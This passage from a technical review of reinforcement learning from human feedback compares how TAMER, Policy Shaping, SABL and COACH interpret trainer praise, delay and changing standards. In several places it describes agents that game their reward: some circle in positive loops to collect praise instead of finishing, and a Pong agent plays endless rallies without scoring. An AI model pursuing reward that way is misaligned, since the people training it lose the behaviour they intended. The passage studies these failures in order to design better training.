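Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Each step closer earns 1 and each step away costs 1, so any walk that returns to its start earns nothing. When γ is below 1, the discounted bonuses over T steps add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. If the agent circles for ever, the first term shrinks to zero. If it reaches the goal, the first term is also zero, provided that the designer gave the goal a potential of 0. Both ways, the bonuses contribute −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the policy that was best without them is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added bonus is safe for every task.

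Ordinary praise doesn't have this form, because people rarely take away as much reward for a step back as they gave for the step forward. A designer could approximate it by asking the trainer how near the agent is to finishing and rewarding the change in the answer. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar, but replaces the trainer with a program that checks which parts of a visual task the agent has completed. The agent gains or loses reward as that total changes. Agents trained this way fully completed 3.2 percentage points more tasks than agents rewarded for the whole total at every step.

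But a bonus that can't change which policy is best can't teach the agent what the trainer wants, so some other reward has to define the task. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the potential at its full value when the task is finished, instead of resetting it to 0, so the changes in potential reward the agent for finishing.

Potential-based shaping can change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning the bonuses have the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's starting action values. If a poorly chosen potential makes those values too low, the time the agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

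### A goal that leads somewhere

Knox and Stone tested a remedy that keeps the trainer's praise but removes the penalty for finishing. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and the algorithm treats the move as one more step in a continuing task, meaning one that never ends. In the example, repeating the five-step route for ever is now worth about 276 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 50 for the loop.

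Uniform generosity no longer matters either, because adding a constant c to every signal adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy and so leaves their ranking unchanged. But the remedy doesn't help if the trainer favours the loop itself. A loop that earned 3 per step would still beat the route, which averages only 2.8.

The researchers repeated the maze study as a continuing task, with 107 trainers. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Agents with generous trainers no longer did worse. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward alone.

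To find out whether far-sightedness had any advantage, the researchers started each agent that had learned the task from each of ten squares off the usual route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. The researchers then blocked the usual route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 found a way round, compared with one of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted agents seem to have learned something about the goal as well as the moves that earned praise. The obstacle test is the better evidence for this, because agents with different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice on the ten squares.

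### When the agent plans close to home

VI-TAMER can revalue the whole maze 40 times per step because the maze has only 30 squares. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on states near its current one, as Q-learning and many other common algorithms do. Knox and Stone built a version that planned by simulating walks of up to 40 steps from the agent's current square. They kept the task continuing, with a discount factor of 0.99. The median agent took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for an agent that revalued every square.

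They suspect generous praise is again the cause. Every square starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the values of the squares the agent has visited. Unvisited squares stay at zero and look worse, so the agent goes back to where it has been. The trainer can't praise moves near the goal because the agent never makes them. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but the agent would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had already punished, and would seem unable to learn.

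The car showed a similar pattern. At a discount factor of 0.99, making the task continuing shortened attempts by an average of 153 steps, but the car still did much worse than at 0.7.

In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water was. The far-sighted agent that revalued every square did best when the task was continuing. But in the episodic version, it was significantly less likely to reach the goal ten times than the agent that planned locally. The researchers attribute this to the local planner being worse at finding positive circuits. If they are right, a better planner could cause an agent that now finishes its task to start circling, even if the trainer's feedback stays the same.

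## Is a trainer's signal a reward, a label or a comparison with current behaviour?

Positive circuits arise when an agent treats praise as a reward to be added up. Four algorithms interpret the same button press differently. TAMER treats it as a score for the action. Policy Shaping treats it as a vote on whether the action was right, and SABL does the same but also treats silence as feedback. COACH treats it as a comparison between the action and what the agent usually does. Each interpretation assumes something about how the trainer behaves and goes wrong when that assumption is false.

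### A score to predict

TAMER comes from Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argue that a trainer who watches an agent has already considered the long-term effects of each action, so the signal is a verdict on the action as a whole. The agent then has no need to add up future signals. It only has to predict what the trainer would give for each action, and take the action with the highest prediction. When a signal h arrives for action a in state s, the agent corrects its prediction Ĥ:

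Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

Suppose the prediction Ĥ is 0.4 and the step size α is 0.5. A signal of 1 raises the prediction to 0.7, but a signal of 0.2 lowers it to 0.3, even though 0.2 is praise. In larger tasks, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the situation, so a signal for one action also changes the predictions for similar actions.

The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in the order the trainer would. Knox and Stone also found that the agent didn't need to try random actions. If the trainer scolds an action often enough, the prediction for that action drops below the prediction for another, and the agent tries that one instead. This only works if the trainer is willing to scold. An agent whose predictions all start at zero will stick with the first action that earns mild praise, because the actions it hasn't tried still have lower predictions.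 This is a real weakness because most trainers praise more than they scold.

When the trainer gives no signal, TAMER changes nothing. Knox and Stone explain that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result.

Nine people used TAMER to teach agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compare this with four algorithms that had no trainer. By the third game, one of them was clearing five lines and the others almost none. But given 3,000 games, one of the four reached 586,103 lines. Most of the TAMER trainers stopped after five games because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

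Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they chose a learning method for TAMER that could adapt to changing feedback. However, TAMER updates its predictions only for the actions that get feedback and for similar ones, so its predictions for other actions still reflect the trainer's earlier, lower standards.

### A vote on whether the action was right

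Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, ignore the size of the signal. They treat each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C, the trainer's consistency. Let D be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state. If the action starts with an even chance of being right, and the trainer's errors are independent, then

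P(right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

If a trainer's feedback is correct with probability C = 0.8, each net approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. One net approval gives a probability of 0.80, and two give 0.94. Seven approvals and five disapprovals also give 0.94, because only the difference counts. With a less consistent trainer, at C = 0.55, two net approvals give only 0.60.

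The agent also learns from the environment's reward, and it combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose its experience on square 2 of the corridor gives a 0.3 chance that right is the better step and a 0.7 chance that left is. Two net approvals for right give 0.94 for right and 0.06 for left. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives right a probability of 0.87. If the agent's experience had given right only a 0.01 chance, the same two approvals would have raised it to just 0.14. A trainer therefore has most influence where the agent is still unsure, and nobody has to decide how quickly that influence should fade.

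Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. On a scale where 0 is the unaided learner's score and 1 is the maximum possible, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man with perfect feedback on every action, compared with 0.58 for the best of three methods that turn labels into numeric rewards. When only 55% of labels were correct, Policy Shaping did about as well as the unaided learner, while the other three did worse. However, with labels on half of the actions and 80% of them correct, one of the other methods did better than Policy Shaping in Pac-Man (0.25 compared with 0.13).

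The designer has to set C, the assumed probability that a label is correct. If C is too low, the agent wastes good feedback, and if it is too high, a few wrong labels can mislead the agent where feedback is rare. The assumption that errors are independent is probably a bigger problem, because it treats trainer bias as if it were variance. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, five repetitions of the same mistake make the agent 99.9% sure that the mistaken label is correct.

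Even so, Cederborg and colleagues got good results with real people. They had 26 volunteers judge the moves in recorded Pac-Man games, then used each person's labels to guide an agent through 1,000 new games. On the harder of two boards, the agent's average score was 354 with no teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with people. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked many moves from others as wrong, while the volunteers accepted several ways to win.

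### The same feedback as a reward and as a label

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort interactive methods by which part of the agent the feedback changes: its reward, its policy, its exploration or its estimates of value. Comparing methods from different groups is hard because they usually differ in other ways too. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, kept most of the rest the same. Their agent drove the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, and it learned both from a programmed reward R and from a trainer. It used the trainer's predicted feedback, Ĥ, in one of two ways:

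- as a reward: learn from R(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)
- as advice: choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)

The first version adds predicted praise to the long-run total that the agent tries to maximise, while the second uses it only to influence the current choice. The weight w rises where the trainer has recently given feedback and fades after the trainer stops.

Each agent drove for 500 attempts, and a person trained it during ten of them. Both versions improved immediately. Within 50 attempts after training ended, the version that used praise as a reward got much worse, and it took about another 100 attempts to recover. The other version kept its gains and beat the agent that learned without a trainer. Knox and colleagues attribute the drop to the first agent continuing to build long-run estimates from predicted praise after training ended. The trainers were two of the authors,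 so this isn't evidence about ordinary users. But any user could easily miss a drop that starts only after they have stopped training and left.

### What silence means

TAMER and Policy Shaping both ignore a trainer's silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) argues that this wastes information. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing about mistakes, so a dog can learn something from a missing treat.

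Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The chance of misjudging an action is ε. The chance of staying silent is μ+ after an action the trainer thinks is correct, and μ− after one the trainer thinks is wrong. The probability of silence is then

after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

after a wrong action: εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

If these two probabilities differ, the trainer's silence is evidence about whether the action was right. The table shows how each response changes the odds that it was, using an error rate of 0.05.

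| Trainer's habit | μ+ | μ− | Praise | Scolding | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and scolds | 0.1 | 0.1 | × 19 | ÷ 19 | no change |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | × 19 | ÷ 19 | ÷ 6.1 |
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 19 | ÷ 19 | × 6.1 |

SABL treats praise and scolding the same way as Policy Shaping with C = 0.95. Only the last column, which covers silence, is new, and it can do harm if the designer assumes the wrong habit for the trainer. In a simulated grid with a trainer who mostly praised, SABL needed about 65 steps to identify the task when it assumed the right habit and 153 when it ignored silence. When it assumed a trainer who mostly scolded, it failed in most runs because it treated the silence after each mistake as approval.

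A second version, I-SABL, learns the habit during training. Once praise and scolding have made the right action clear in some situations, the agent can check whether silence there has tended to follow correct actions or mistakes. It then gives every action a score,

a × (praises − scoldings) + b × silences

where a is positive and b takes its sign from the trainer's apparent habit. In the same simulation, I-SABL needed about 69 steps, nearly as few as when SABL knew the habit from the start.

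Loftin and colleagues also tested both versions with people. The learner was a cartoon dog that had to chase away rats arriving from 12 points around the screen. In 227 sessions with volunteers, 125 trainers mostly praised, 93 used both praise and scolding, and only six mostly scolded. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, which raised the share who mostly praised. Among paid online workers training the same dog, only 14% of sessions fitted that pattern.

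In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numbers. The gain must have come from treating signals as votes, because SABL assumed a trainer who used praise and scolding equally and so ignored silence. In the second study, which tested learning from silence, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. About three quarters of those sessions began with a trainer who mostly praised, which is where inferring the trainer's habit should help most.

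Cederborg and colleagues found that people were silent for 30% of Pac-Man's moves. Counting silence as approval improved learning, even for people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The researchers acknowledge that part of this improvement may be due to the quality of the moves rather than what people meant by silence. The recorded moves came from experimenters playing the game and were better than random, so an agent that counted every move as good also did better than one that counted every move as bad.

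The instructions mattered too. The agent's average score on the harder board fell from 413 to 371 when people were told that silence would count as approval, but was 410 when they were told the opposite. The first group had been asked to praise only moves they were sure were best, so they may have held back labels that would have helped.

### A comparison with what the agent usually does

TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL all assume that an action in a given state has a fixed merit, which the trainer reports more or less accurately. COACH drops this assumption and uses the signal as the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), in its policy-gradient update. The value V is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

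V(s) = sum over a of π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

So V rises as the agent improves, and the advantage of any action falls. Suppose a dog has three ways home. Walking through the flowerbeds is worth 0, a long detour 6 and the shortest path 10. These values stay fixed while the dog's habits change.

| Dog's usual route | V | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbeds | 0 | +6 | +10 |
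| Half flowerbeds, half detour | 3 | +3 | +7 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Shortest path | 10 | −4 | 0 |

The detour deserves praise while the dog is still trampling the flowers, no response once it has become a habit, and a scolding once the dog has learned something better. MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar three-action argument to show that the advantage reproduces two practices of animal trainers. Trainers gradually stop rewarding what an animal has mastered, and they reward a partial improvement at first but punish it later.

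COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. The trainer can't see the agent's policy, so they have to judge what the agent usually does by watching it.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated grid. When the feedback was the exact advantage, COACH did best and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved, as expected with feedback built to suit COACH. This version of TAMER adds each signal to a running total instead of correcting a prediction, so the 29% isn't good evidence about the 2009 algorithm. A more useful result came from feedback that gave the same praise for every correct step, however well the agent was doing. This feedback suited TAMER, but COACH did almost as well.

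### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer sent signals of +1, +4 or −1 from a game controller. Three of the behaviours were following a pink ball, keeping a set distance from it, and backing away from it and hiding. The other two combined simpler lessons. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it, one object at a time, to approach and then turn away. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball and then used the ball as a lure.

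With COACH the robot learned all five, each in under two minutes including the time to check the result. With TAMER it learned only the first three, and it kept forgetting earlier lessons when it learned new ones. In the back-and-forth task, it had forgotten part of the ball lesson by the time it had learned the cylinder lesson, and it drifted off course. The lure failed because TAMER, unlike this version of COACH, can't apply one reward to a long sequence of past actions.

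The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which is how COACH assumes people train. The results, which MacGlashan and colleagues describe as qualitative, show that COACH suits such a trainer on a real robot with a noisy camera, but they don't show that a newcomer would train the same way.

### One trainer, four rules

Suppose a robot can only stay still or drive forward, and it should stay still whenever it sees a ball. The trainer praises the first five correct stays with 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, then gives no more feedback, even though every stay is equally correct.

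Suppose TAMER has learned from earlier lessons to predict 1.0 for staying and 0.5 for driving, which was correct when only the cylinder was there. With a step size of 0.5, the five signals take the prediction for staying to 1.0, 0.9, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.39. Driving then has the higher score, so the robot drives off. This is how the TurtleBot unlearned its lesson after one weak reward. If the trainer had given full praise once and then no signal, the prediction would have stayed at 1.0. TAMER can therefore cope with praise that becomes rarer but not weaker, and a designer could avoid much of the problem with a button that sends only one strength of praise.

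Policy Shaping counts five approvals. At C = 0.8, it is 99.9% sure that staying is right, and the silence doesn't change this.

SABL works well until the trainer stops praising. If it assumes a trainer who mostly praises, each silence divides the odds that staying was right by 6.1. Five praises can outweigh eight silences but not nine, so after the ninth the robot treats staying as wrong. I-SABL might recover because it keeps re-estimating the trainer's habit, but it assumes that the habit doesn't change during the session.

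Some of Loftin and colleagues' participants changed habits like this. One described rewarding every correct move at first and only occasional ones later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence in such a session means "wrong" early on, but later it may mean nothing or even "right". Loftin and colleagues list this as a limit of their model. In about 15% of sessions in their first volunteer study, the trainer's habits changed category between the first half and the second.

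With COACH, all praise, however weak, makes the robot more likely to stay. If the probability of staying starts at 50% and α is 1, the five signals raise it to 76%. Learning stops when the praise stops. The robot keeps what it has learned, but a trainer who tapers off too early leaves it only partly trained.

| Rule | Weaker praise | Silence | Robot at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | lowers the score | ignored | drives off |
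| Policy Shaping | counts as a full vote | ignored | stays |
| SABL, expecting mostly praise | counts as a full vote | counts against staying | drives off after the ninth silence |
| COACH | still strengthens staying | ignored | stays about three times in four |

MacGlashan and colleagues write that neither Policy Shaping nor SABL supports a trainer who gradually reduces praise. This seems too harsh on Policy Shaping, which ignores the size of praise and so is unaffected when it shrinks.

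Their objection is much stronger when the trainer's feedback changes sign. Suppose the trainer praises a dog's detour ten times while it is an improvement, then starts scolding it once the trainer expects a better route. Policy Shaping needs ten scoldings to get back to an even chance, unless a better route has collected more votes in the meantime. TAMER adapts much faster. At a step size of 0.5, two scoldings of −1 lower a prediction from 1 to −0.5.

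COACH starts changing the policy in the right direction immediately, but it can learn slowly. When there are only two actions, the change in its policy is proportional to the probability of the action the agent didn't take. If the agent is already 99% likely to take the detour, one scolding barely changes that probability. For the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adjusts the robot's preference for each action directly, which they say responds faster.

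### Is human feedback close to an advantage?

The case for COACH depends on how people give feedback. The virtual-dog experiment showed that the sign of people's feedback for the same step can depend on the dog's earlier behaviour, as the advantage does. But the size of their feedback doesn't match the advantage very well.

Because V is the average of the action values, an agent's advantages average exactly zero over its own actions. A trainer who gave true advantages would therefore give as much blame as praise overall, but most trainers give more praise. True advantages would also be zero for an agent that behaves perfectly, yet when people taught a dog that kept getting the route right, they still gave some praise, though less than before.

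COACH can tolerate some of this generosity, since generosity spread evenly across the actions in a state does it no harm on average. It depends on the differences in feedback between those actions being right. The virtual-dog experiment didn't measure these differences, because every dog took the same step.

The garden-path teachers who praised any step on the path, in either direction, got these differences wrong. COACH would learn from their feedback to stay on the path, but not which way to walk.

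More recent evidence is mixed. The uneven scores that Ji and Chen found in 2025 could come from policy-dependent feedback or from inconsistency. In the 2025 card-game study by Georgiou and colleagues, the cards the robot had just picked explained most of the variation in a typical person's scores, so the robot's past performance could explain little of it. This fits a fixed score better than an advantage, but the test could detect policy-dependence only if people thought the robot's play was getting better or worse.

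The interface may explain part of the difference. A scale from 1 to 10 looks like a school grade, so people may try to give equal work equal marks. Buttons for praise and scolding are closer to how people talk to a pupil, and few people keep praising a pupil for something the pupil mastered long ago. Researchers could test this by having the same people teach the same improving agent with each interface.

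Even if people's feedback did approximate an advantage, it might not be enough for harder tasks. Guan Wang, who helped develop COACH, later concluded that complex tasks can be hard to learn directly from feedback. In Wang's thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (2020), trainers instead break a task into parts and explain them in ordinary language, and praise and blame are only part of what the agent learns from.

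## How do noise, delay and shifting standards destabilise learning?

A trainer who is equally generous towards every action doesn't change COACH's average update. But the agent changes its policy after individual signals, and many of these updates can move the policy in the wrong direction even when their average is right.

### Generous praise makes updates noisier

Take a robot that is equally likely to step left or right, with a single adjustable number θ, as in the corridor. This time the advantages are +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. The gradient is +0.5 after a step right and −0.5 after a step left. With a step size of 1, the change in θ is

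after right: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

after left: −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25

Whichever way the robot steps, right becomes more likely. Now the trainer adds 1 to every signal:

after right: 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

after left: 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25

The mean is still 0.25, but the variance has risen from 0 to 0.25, and half of the updates now make the wrong step more likely.

The mean stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, whatever θ is:

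sum over a of π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ (sum over a of π(a | s)) = ∇ 1 = 0

Adding a constant c to every signal therefore adds c × 0 = 0 to the average update. But it shifts each update by 0.5c in one direction or the other, which adds c²/4 to the variance. Random errors with a standard deviation of σ add σ²/4. So a perfectly consistent trainer who is too generous by 1 adds as much variance to this robot's updates as an unbiased trainer whose signals have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.

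Early bad luck also tends to reinforce itself, because praise for stepping left makes the robot more likely to step left again. If the trainer keeps giving 1.5 and 0.5, there is a 17% chance that the robot's first three steps are all to the left, in which case the probability of stepping right falls from 50% to 34%. Without the extra praise, that probability would have risen after every step.

### What a baseline can't fix

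The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, such as a running average of the trainer's signals in each state. Here the average is 1, so subtracting it returns the signals to +0.5 and −0.5 and removes the extra variance. This works only if the trainer is equally generous about both actions and responds to both.

| Trainer's habit | Signal for right | Signal for left | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
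| Adds 1 to both | 1.5 | 0.5 | right +0.5, left −0.5 |
| Adds 1 to left only | 0.5 | 0.5 | both 0 |
| Adds 1.5 to left only | 0.5 | 1.0 | right −0.25, left +0.25 |
| Praises right, ignores left (silence counts as 0) | 1 | 0 | right +0.5, left −0.5 |
| Praises right, ignores left (silence left out) | 1 | none | right 0, left no update |

In the third row, the baseline removes the scatter and leaves every update pointing towards the wrong action.

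The designer also has to know what a trainer's silence means before choosing a baseline. COACH makes no update when the trainer is silent, so a trainer who only praises correct steps can teach this robot without a baseline. If the algorithm subtracts the average of the signals it has received, praise of 1 becomes 0 and learning stops. Counting silence as 0 avoids this but turns every silence into mild criticism. Once the robot has mastered the step and the trainer has gone quiet, the algorithm would punish correct steps until the running average fell to zero.

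### Which action was the praise for?

People react too slowly for their feedback to refer to the step just taken, as we have assumed so far. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a button press could refer to any step from 6 to 24 steps earlier. If the robot had turned away from the ball 15 steps earlier and was now approaching it, a press meant as praise could refer to either action. MacGlashan and colleagues assumed a fixed delay of 6 steps, which suits a trainer with fast reactions.

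Another approach is to spread each signal over recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, did this for a version of TAMER that predicts feedback with a neural network. If an action lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ and the signal arrived at time t, the action's weight is

w = probability that the delay is between t − t₂ and t − t₁

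The network then adjusts its prediction for each action to reduce w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]², so actions the trainer probably didn't mean have little effect.

The choice of delay distribution mattered a great deal when people trained agents to play a bowling video game, in which the player positions the ball, releases it and can make it spin once on its way down the lane. Nine trainers used a uniform distribution, which treated all delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely. Eight used a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve that an earlier TAMER paper had suggested, with a mean delay of 0.56 seconds. Agents learned better with the uniform distribution. Warnell and colleagues explain that trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform distribution puts 54% of its weight in that interval, but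 the gamma distribution puts only 0.6% there, so it gave almost all the credit to whatever the agent was doing while the ball rolled.

This systematic error had little to do with reaction time. People can't judge a throw until they see its result, so a designer needs to consider when the outcome becomes visible as well as how fast people press buttons.

With the flat distribution, agents passed their trainers' average score after about seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better than the person who had trained them. But a wide window can also assign feedback to the wrong actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested Deep TAMER in Minecraft, with each signal spread over actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. The agent could turn left or right, and the windows of successive signals overlapped, so praise for one turn also reached the opposite turn.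 As a result, the agent ended up turning back and forth.

A designer can instead slow the task down. In that Minecraft study, the game ran at a fifth of its normal speed. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a system that paused after every step, and they note that less experienced people need longer to decide on their feedback. A pause makes it clear which action the person is judging, but it slows training and isn't possible halfway through a real throw.

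### How far back should credit go?

COACH spreads credit with an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less. At each step, the algorithm updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The decay rate λ is a number from 0 to 1. A signal applies in full to the latest action, is multiplied by λ for the action before it, by λ² for the one before that, and so on. With a fixed delay of 6 steps, this weighting starts from the action taken 6 steps ago.

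For example, suppose a trainer reacts after half a second, which is 15 steps. The algorithm assumes a delay of 6 steps, so the action the trainer meant is 9 steps older than the one that gets full credit. The last column of the table gives the long-run variance of the trace relative to that of a single gradient. It assumes the agent's action choices are independent, which makes this ratio 1/(1 − λ²).

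| λ | Credit halves every | Weight on the action the trainer meant | Variance of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no trace | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 seconds | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 seconds | 0.63 | 10.3 |
| 0.9999 | 3.8 minutes | 1.00 | 5,000 |

With no trace, all the credit goes to the wrong action every time. A longer trace reaches the right action, but it also credits many others, and their gradients add noise. At 0.95, the action the trainer meant gets only about 3% of the total credit. This does little harm if the robot was doing the same thing for the whole second, but much more if it had just changed actions.

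MacGlashan and colleagues used a decay factor of 0.95 for ordinary praise and scolding. They used 0.9999 for a reward of +4, so that one press could reinforce everything the robot had done while following the ball to the cylinder. At that setting, an action from two minutes earlier still gets 70% of the credit. The trainer has to be satisfied with the whole sequence before pressing the button, because any mistakes in it get nearly the same reward as the correct actions.

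### Feedback that goes out of date

People give feedback too rarely for a neural network to learn enough by using each signal only once. Deep TAMER therefore keeps every signal in a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm samples repeatedly. Its trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, while the network learned from the buffer every 10 steps. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compared learning with and without a replay buffer, using a simulated teacher with several error rates. In a car-racing game, the agent learned far less from the corrections without the buffer. But the simulated teacher was a fixed policy, whereas human trainers often raise their standards as the agent improves.

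Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, has to deal with this directly, since it treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. It stores short windows of up to ten steps, each ending in a signal from the trainer. When it reuses a window, it multiplies each gradient by an importance ratio:

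probability of the action under the current policy / probability when the agent took it

Multiplying old feedback by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one corrects for how often the agent now chooses that action, but it doesn't update the trainer's judgement. In the earlier example of the dog with three ways home, the detour had an advantage of +6 when the dog usually walked through the flowerbeds and −4 once it had learned the shortest path. If the detour's probability has fallen from 10% to 5%, the ratio halves the old praise. But the ratio is never negative, so it can't change that praise into the scolding the trainer would give now.

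The researchers saw some signs of instability from replay. Two of them trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, giving fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes. Late in training, the patrolling agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room after a few updates from the replay buffer, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. Deep COACH almost always recovered, but Deep TAMER sometimes didn't.

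Deep COACH also adds an entropy bonus to the update, a term that keeps the action probabilities close to even. The agent always takes its most probable action, so when the probabilities are close, a few signals can change what it does. With the one-number policy, a single scolding can reverse a preference of 55% to 45%, but reversing one of 99% to 1% takes about a hundred. In the same Minecraft tests, the original COACH sometimes settled so firmly on one action that no amount of feedback could change it. However, when the probabilities are close, one mistaken signal can also change the agent's behaviour.

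Discarding old feedback is a simpler remedy, and the error formula from the first section shows how much to keep. Suppose the trainer's standard rises by 0.01 with each signal, and the signals also have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the last n signals is out of date by (n − 1)/2 signals, so its mean squared error is

[0.01 × (n − 1)/2]² + 1/n

| Signals kept | Error from the changed standard | Error from noise | Total |
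|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 27 | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.255 |

Keeping about 27 signals is best here. Keeping 100 is worse than keeping 5, although 100 would be better if noise were the only problem. The buffers in the Minecraft experiments had no size limit, which was probably reasonable with fewer than 100 signals but would be riskier over a long session.

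### A reward that changes during training

When an agent learns from a reward model, the reward changes as new comparisons arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that use only fresh experience from the current policy (on-policy learning), so each update uses the latest version of the reward model. However, the agent discards its experience after using it, so it needs much more.

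They also rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine either one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later did this every 100,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Rescaling acts as a crude baseline that subtracts the same average in every state, so if a trainer is generous only in some situations, the extra praise there remains.

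To keep the reward model steady, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three models. Each learned from a different random sample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward was the average of their rescaled predictions. Averaging reduces errors caused by the particular comparisons each model saw, but it can't remove a mistake that all the models learn from the same trainer.

Their assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time limits the damage from a single wrong click. Training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model scores one clip 10 points above another and the person picks the worse one, the penalty is 10 under the plain Bradley-Terry formula. With the 10% assumption, P can't fall below 0.05, so the penalty can't exceed 3.0. Training can then leave the model in disagreement with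 that click instead of changing many scores to fit it.

The reward model needs new comparisons throughout training, because the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged as it improves. In experiments that collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model learned just part of the task. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

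*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses old experience when the reward model changes. Its agent learns from a replay buffer, where each stored step initially has a reward from the version of the model in use when the step was recorded. If an early version gave a movement 0.8 and the latest gives similar movements 0.1, the agent would learn from a mixture of the two. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward whenever the model changes, which requires no further work from the trainer. This significantly improved performance in a test with a simulated four-legged walker and 1,400 comparisons. Letting the agent explore by itself before the first comparison, so that people had more varied behaviour to judge, improved it further.

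Relabelling updates the model's predictions but not the comparisons it learned from, so if a trainer's preferences have changed, the old answers are still in the data. Changing standards may affect comparisons less than praise, because a trainer whose standards have risen equally for both clips will still prefer the same one. Lee and colleagues couldn't test this in their main experiments because they used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

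### Frequent or consistent?

Some feedback is wrong even when it arrives on time and the trainer's standards stay the same. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it is better for a trainer to respond more often or to be right more often. A simulated robot learned to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way, while a second agent that had already learned the task sometimes told it which action to take. The researchers varied how often the second agent gave advice and how often the advice was right.

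When an agent received advice on a quarter of its steps and 75% of that advice was right, it did not do significantly better than an agent learning alone. Results were also similar to learning alone when 80% of the advice was right, but at 95% they were close to those with perfect advice. More frequent advice barely helped at any level of accuracy, and it made results slightly worse when 75% of it was right.

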